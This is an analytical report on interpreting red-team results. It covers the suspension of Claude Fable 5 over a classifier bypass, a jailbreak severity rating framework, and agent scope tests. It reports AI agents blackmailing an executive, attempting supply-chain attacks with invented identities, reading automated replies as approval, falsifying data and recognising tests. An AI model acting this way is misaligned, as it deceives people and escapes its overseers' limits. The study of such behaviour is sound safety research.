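Even totals from the same company can measure hours differently. For the 1,736 hours, Cunningham and colleagues counted activity in five-minute slots, whereas Sharma and colleagues had chosen a slot length to fit the survey. If a tester sends queries at 10:00, 10:20 and 10:40 and thinks in between, five-minute slots give 15 minutes of work, while half-hour slots give an hour.

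Teams also repeat each other's work. If ten teams each spend ten hours on a system, and each uses the first eight to try the same well-known techniques, their 100 hours include only 28 hours of distinct searching. Adding more teams like these would increase the chance of a discovery more slowly than the total hours.

The first person to break a system may need 100 hours, but once the method is published, others need only the time, and perhaps the skill, to apply it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, accounts for this in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scheme scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy.

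A developer that runs its own model can block a published jailbreak, so attackers have to repeat some of the work to find a variant. It can't do this for an open-weight model, because people run their own copies, and a jailbreak that took experts days to find will keep working on those copies for anyone who reads about it.

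## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over one jailbreak

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline worldwide, three days after releasing it. The US government had restricted the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Outside testers had earlier spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. The two results are consistent, because a bypass that works on a few requests isn't universal. The dispute was over whether a narrow bypass justified withdrawing the model.

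### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The main difference is that Fable 5 has safety classifiers. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as exploit development.

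In its launch post, Anthropic reported several tests of these classifiers. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. A bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside teams also found none on long tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns at each task and could start again when the classifiers blocked it. Some of its attacks presumably worked, because Anthropic adds that these tasks were mostly simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on complex, realistic ones.

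By the 3/n rule, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak shows only that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. The bounty result also gives no rate for narrower jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

### The order of 12 June

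*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It isn't clear why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

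The two sides describe 12 June differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce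 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic when it extended Mythos access to about 50 more organisations. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models, though the presidential adviser David Sacks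 denied any connection. The order is therefore an imperfect example of how a government responds to a red-team finding.

The process was quick and unusual. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of the public detail about the finding comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

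Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report.

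This is good evidence that the outputs were not dangerous, but Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts each weaker model needed or whether the testers told it where to look. A model that needs 100 tries to find a flaw is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

The exploit code also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the whole finding as routine defensive work. Anthropic's July post on Fable 5's safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block, but puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find in a low-risk category. At least one output therefore seems to belong in the category that Anthropic itself considered high-risk, even if the exploit was simple.

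### A broken rule or a gain for the attacker

In the administration's view, the classifiers kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills, and a trusted partner had bypassed them. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks as finding it "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak that makes a cyberweapon usable could be anything but serious. Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

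The best argument for this position is that the Amazon report gave only a lower bound on what the bypass could do. Getting past a filter and finding a simple flaw doesn't show whether the same method would also find flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic compared the outputs in the report with those of other models, but its posts don't mention trying the technique on harder targets. A bypass also exposes more when the model behind the filter is more capable, which makes the comparison with GPT-5.5 less reassuring. An administration official made a similar point to Axios, saying that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set.

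Anthropic's best argument rests on how it sets its classifiers, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. It calls this zone the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets an answer from inside the margin breaks a rule but gains almost nothing. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor.

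If a jailbreak's severity depends only on whether it broke a developer's rule, cautious developers look worst. For example, one company might forbid any search for vulnerabilities while another, with an equally capable model, forbids only writing exploits. A prompt that gets both models to list the flaws in a file is a jailbreak of the first model but ordinary use of the second, although both users get the same help. The first company could reduce its jailbreak count by forbidding less.

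A rule against any bypass would also be impossible to meet. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could get around. No amount of testing could show that Fable 5 had such guardrails. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything new.

The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers obtained. It is weaker on what the bypass might have made possible, which was the more important question on 12 June. Officials had a reason to want a quick answer, but a 90-minute deadline left no time for testing. Both sides would have learned more by running the technique on a few hard problems than by arguing over whether to call it a jailbreak.

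### Blocked in over 99% of cases

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

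The 99% figure is for one known technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to stop. As with the static tests of the twelve defences, a high score doesn't predict how well the classifier will work against a changed method. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of tests. One failure in 150 tests and ten in 5,000 would both fit the claim, but the true failure rate could be as high as about 3.7% in the first case and about 0.4% in the second, at 95% confidence.

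When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so if it helps, the user gets much the same result. This fallback would be reasonable if the concern is Mythos-level skill, but it means the classifier added little protection against the outputs that Amazon reported.

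Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even a small increase can matter when the blocked technique resembles ordinary work. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the others. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for each use of the technique it stopped.

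Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The assessment of the old safeguards is striking because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but its source is Anthropic, not CAISI.

The return rested on a risk evaluation and Anthropic's commitments as well as the classifier. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the decision on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that it had also promised to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances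 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic later relaxed the rule. Its system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, says the model will allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The newer model therefore permits much of what the Amazon researchers needed a bypass to obtain in June.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In response to the suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Frontier Model Forum released a similar draft scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales, and Tom's Hardware describes the ends of each scale. The last column of this table applies the scales to the Amazon finding as an illustration. These scores are not an official rating, and the middle ones are rough judgements.

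| Scale | A score of 0 | A score of 3 | Amazon finding (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards | 0 on Anthropic's evidence, up to 3 if the bypass opened Mythos-level work |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for unrelated kinds of attack without redesign | 1, for finding several flaws and exploiting one |
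| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 2, for a simple request whose results still need work |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 2, for a method found within days but not public |

Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while the other two scales measure how likely people are to find and use it. The four scores are added to give the final rating, from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Without the ceiling, a jailbreak that scored 0 for capability gain and 3 on everything else would total 9 out of 12. A jailbreak that scored 0 for scope and 3 on everything else would get the same total, although only the second gives an attacker new abilities.

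For the Amazon finding, the scores other than capability gain add up to 5. A capability gain score of 3 would bring the total to 8 out of 12, which looks serious, but a score of 0 would keep the finding at the bottom of the scale whatever the other scores are. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about, and the framework would have helped them mainly by showing which test to run.

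Such a test could use flaws that Mythos 5 finds much more often than public models do. Suppose each model gets the same number of attempts at 50 of these flaws, and Mythos 5 finds 30 while the best public model finds 3. If Fable 5 with the bypass also finds 3, the capability gain is close to 0. If it finds 28, the bypass has removed nearly all the protection, even if the only output in the original report was trivial.

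### A baseline that moves

Capability gain compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak scores lower as other models improve, and a rating is meaningful only with a date. Anthropic's July draft, which uses four very similar scales, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public, would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

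A jailbreak's score on this scale can fall even when the danger hasn't. If a company releases a powerful hacking model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model become less severe on the scale because attackers no longer need them, even though defenders are worse off. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but an average of its ratings over several years would be a poor measure of whether AI had become safer.

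Not every scoring system takes this approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scheme from a bounty programme for AI flaws, uses the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the output).

The formula's worked example is a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects with 80% quality, and scores 6.95. The formula doesn't account for whether the attacker could have got the output elsewhere. This makes the score easier to calculate, since it doesn't require a comparison with every other tool. But a jailbreak that unlocks harmless material across the industry could outrank one that exposes a single very capable model.

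According to Business Standard, Microsoft thinks the severity of an incident should also depend on consequences such as unauthorised access to data. By this criterion, jailbreaking an agent that has a company's passwords could be much more severe than jailbreaking a chatbot, even if the attacker used the same prompt and the model has the same skills.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that limited jailbreaks are dangerous when attackers use them in high-risk domains. The framework's scope scale could understate this danger. A jailbreak that reliably produced one devastating exploit would score 0 for scope because it worked on a single target. Anthropic's draft addresses this by treating the calculated level as a minimum, which reviewers can raise for an especially dangerous output.

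Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to Anthropic's proposal, says the proposal matters mainly because it shows AI companies reaching a conclusion that specialists in software vulnerabilities reached years ago. Those specialists rate software flaws with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The Forum has invited comments on its own draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

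The draft also leans towards Anthropic's side of the June dispute by giving capability gain the most weight, which is Anthropic's view of severity. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, although Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether the company had helped write the draft. The view is reasonable, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that other models can do the same thing. Outsiders would need the prompts, the number of attempts and the results for each model to check such a score.

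## Testing whether an agent stays within its permitted scope

Unlike the tests covered so far, a scope test has no attacker trying to make the system break a rule. The tester gives an AI agent a legitimate task, sets limits on what it may do, and leaves open a way to cross them. The result is usually the share of runs (complete attempts at the task) in which the agent overstepped.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own scope tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right because these rates depend heavily on the scenario.

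### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

To test what caused the blackmail, Anthropic also ran a control in which nobody threatened to replace the agent and its goal didn't conflict with the company's. The blackmail stopped, so the models evidently didn't blackmail people whenever they came across a secret. Instructing the models not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

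The 96% figure does not estimate how often AI agents blackmail people at work, because Anthropic deliberately left the agent few options besides blackmail and failure. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), many of them at AISI, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on "scheming" AI (models that secretly pursue their own aims) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better controls, clearer hypotheses and less talk of what models "want".

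The complaint about controls applies less to Anthropic's study than to many others. The artificial set-up is a serious problem for anyone who treats the rate as a forecast, but Anthropic presented the work as a search for possible failures, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the rate is 96% or 40%. A year later, a case that nobody had staged occurred during AISI's own testing.

### 122 runs with live internet access

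AISI measures hacking skill with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in July 2026. The agents had real internet access so that they could download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. A review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

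In the worst sequence of actions, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to try to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
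|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Counting by run gives an overall rate of 8.2%, which does not describe any of the seven models. The rates for individual models are more useful, but they count a long campaign of deception the same as one small step outside the range. Counting by action gives 19, but most of those actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Sorting by severity puts the attempted supply-chain attack first, and that attack matters more than either count when deciding whether to give such an agent internet access.

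The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than nine independent runs would be. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes went outside the scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

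According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. Those settings explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why one agent, without being told to, invented identities to deceive them. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation that treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as its developers and users intended.

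### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested the same behaviour in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulate the whole cyber evaluation, including the results of every action the agent takes. The agent faces a difficult challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to be on by accident. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

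Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. During the runs, Astra also created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

A completed attack is a stricter criterion than the one AISI used in July, when failed attempts also counted. Under the stricter criterion, the July count would have been zero, because the human maintainer rejected the code. In the simulation, a language model plays the maintainer. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a simulated reviewer that was deceived into approving the code. A more suspicious reviewer would have lowered the rate without any change in Astra. The rate also depends on both an agent's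 willingness to attack and its skill, so some of Astra's lead over the older models may come from better hacking.

AISI tested how much the wording of the scope mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra showed the out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet targets were allowed. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to two of 500 (0.4%). The 12% therefore mostly measures how often Astra acted as if anything not prohibited was allowed, while the 0.4% measures how often it broke an explicit rule. The explicit wording reduced the rate by about 97%, but a thousand equally tempting tasks would still produce about four breaches.

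The 12% and the 29.2% come from different sets of runs, since no whole number of runs out of 499 rounds to 29.2%. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September, while AISI was still doing follow-up experiments, and AISI published its post on 28 September. The sets may differ in scenarios, settings or the definition of a breach, so the difference between the 29.2% and the 0.4% is not a reliable measure of the effect of clearer instructions.

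Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. According to the system card, Astra tried to ask in 81% of cases and went ahead after only automated replies in 27%. An agent that asks first is easier to supervise, so Astra was better than its predecessors in this respect, although it completed more attacks. The test doesn't show what Astra would have done if a person had refused, since "use your best judgement" is close to permission.

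### Opposite rankings of the same two models

In July 2026, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI based a scope test on the incident. It chose the hardest puzzles from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test infrastructure, where the agent was not authorized to look. An agent that attacks this "honeypot" has exceeded its permitted scope, even if its legitimate attempts have repeatedly failed.

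OpenAI also tested how agents respond to an explicit barrier. In one test, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe, and the agent fails if it tries something similar again or works around the block. In another, the agent encounters a warning such as an access error, mostly during low-stakes office work. This table compares the results with AISI's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it uses OpenAI's results at maximum reasoning effort.

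| Test | What counts as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | Completing an attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | Mounting a substantial attack on the planted answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's blocked action | Retrying or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI's warnings | Working round the barrier | 64% | 19% |

OpenAI gave 48% and 0% in its launch announcement for what appears to be the honeypot test, probably at a different setting.

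OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on honeypots of this kind and built the tests with blocks and warnings after training had finished. The training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the improvement seems to have carried over to these new situations. It evidently carried over less well to AISI's scenario, where the agent has to work through a long series of steps involving people outside the task. AISI's results also depend more on skill, because Sol had to complete an attack for it to count, whereas a serious attempt was enough to fail the honeypot test.

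OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope therefore holds for several kinds of barrier, but AISI's result is a clear exception. The system card warns that an attack rate of zero on the honeypot is limited evidence about other tasks. A company that wants to run Astra on long projects with internet access should give AISI's result more weight than the scores of zero.

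### Pressure, alternatives and controls

AISI and OpenAI both pressure their agents by making the task very hard. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an earlier task that a mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

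Rates from such tests apply to agents that are stuck, and most agents usually aren't. To estimate behaviour in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and a monitoring model graded any misconduct by severity. It flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 0.135% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for Astra. It flagged minor misconduct far more often, in 19.46% and 13.62% of tasks respectively. The honeypot test used different definitions, but Sol's 55.4% rate there clearly can't be its rate in everyday use.

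A scenario should also leave the agent an acceptable way to proceed. If the agent can finish the task only by overstepping, the test measures whether it will accept failure, which is useful to know but differs from whether it chooses a safe method when one is available. Every task in OpenAI's workplace tests could be completed safely, though the instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complex. Sol caused harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of these tasks, and Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI added a policy stating when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Much of the harm Sol caused therefore came from a lack of guidance on when to ask.

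What counts as a breach can affect the results as much as the scenario does. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, which includes searching online for the solution. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of AISI's cyber runs. The same model completed no supply-chain attacks, so its zero score on that serious breach did not show that it generally kept to the rules. AISI used a model to detect cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the agents about their conduct could not replace monitoring, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

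A control condition helps to separate a deliberate breach from a mistake. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task labelling data about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In 20,000 control runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. If Astra had been careless at a constant rate, about 34 of the control runs would have contained one. Inability is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a warning about harm might also make a model more careful.

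### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied its effects in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

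The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate is then

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware).

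Suppose a model oversteps its permitted scope in 0.4% of test runs, giving a pass rate of 99.6%. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs and never oversteps in those runs, it oversteps in 4% of the rest. The 4% is the better guide to real use if real tasks don't look like tests. A model that never recognised a test could have the same pass rate, and it might overstep in only about 0.4% of real tasks.

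Testers can't directly measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They usually count the runs in which the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Apollo found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, it found them in 50.6% of Astra's runs. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Apollo also had only three days for its tests.

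More realistic tests reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of them, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios but more often than Sol, which did so in 2.8%. OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage in ordinary coding, though unstated awareness still could. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

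Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate of misbehaviour, because an agent may attack a target it has concluded is fake. Astra often considered this possibility in AISI's simulation and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only in those runs, the 29.2% figure would greatly overstate the danger to real software. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results.

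An agent can also be wrong about being in a simulation, so one that attacks only what it believes to be fake can still attack real systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations during evaluations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then decided that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

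Anthropic found those three cases by reviewing 141,006 cyber evaluation runs, a rate of about 0.002%. That rate is not comparable with AISI's 29.2%, because most of the runs were presumably sealed off from the internet as intended, so the agent could not overstep in this way. Anthropic later described four such incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. It had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no others as severe.

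### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico connects the decision with the kind of behaviour that AISI had found. However, AISI's published result was for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI stopped the release because of its own tests.

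The decision to wait didn't require knowing how often GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep its limits in real use. If a very capable hacking model ignores its limits in a few realistic tests, its developer has enough reason to delay release, because a false alarm costs the developer some months of sales, while a real failure could damage other people's systems. A good result on the same tests would have been a weaker reason to release the model, especially if it had recognised that they were tests.

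OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a pre-release version completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 runs. AISI ran the test without internet access, so the agents could not repeat what happened in July. The test measured how well GPT-6.2 Astra attacks a network it has permission to attack, so the result is not evidence that the model would leave other networks alone. A configuration error also started the model further inside the simulated network than AISI intended.

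## Using red-team results in law and in safety cases

A red-team result describes how well a system resisted particular attackers. To argue from that result that the system is safe enough, a developer must also estimate how much better real attackers might do and how much harm they would cause. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to make this argument but largely lets them set the standard of proof. Researchers have developed one way to make the argument quantitatively.

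### Legal duties in the EU and Illinois

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models on the market. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The article sets no pass rate and does not specify who should attack the model or for how long.

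Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice until a European standard is available, or by proposing other adequate means to the Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties on safety and security. The chairs who led the drafting expected these duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

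Before release, a provider that has signed the Code must evaluate the model, partly through open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code gives red-teaming as one of several example methods. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the Code's appendix as requiring testers to try as hard to draw out the model's abilities as likely misusers could. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and compares the estimate with acceptance criteria it wrote itself. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers get round its safeguards. The Code requires those safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but sets no numerical threshold.

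The provider documents all this in a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It covers how the provider ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at full ability. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why the provider didn't need one.

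The provider must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could expose a very bad judge but probably not a mediocre one. If a judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, the chance that the samples include a misjudged output is 23% with five samples and 95% with 60. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more samples.

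The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. For its most capable models, the provider must generally update the report every six months, and sooner if new evidence seriously undermines the justification. One example in the Code is a development that casts doubt on whether an evaluation predicts behaviour outside the test. If researchers broke a provider's main type of safeguard with adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with most of the twelve defences they tested, the provider would probably have to revise its report.

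Not requiring a pass rate is sensible, because a provider could easily meet one by choosing weak attacks. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed, the model resists 80%. Adding 300 attacks that never work raises this to 95% without making anyone safer. But without a required rate, a provider can write lenient criteria and then meet them. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law, but the company still defines and manages serious risks based on its own Preparedness Framework.

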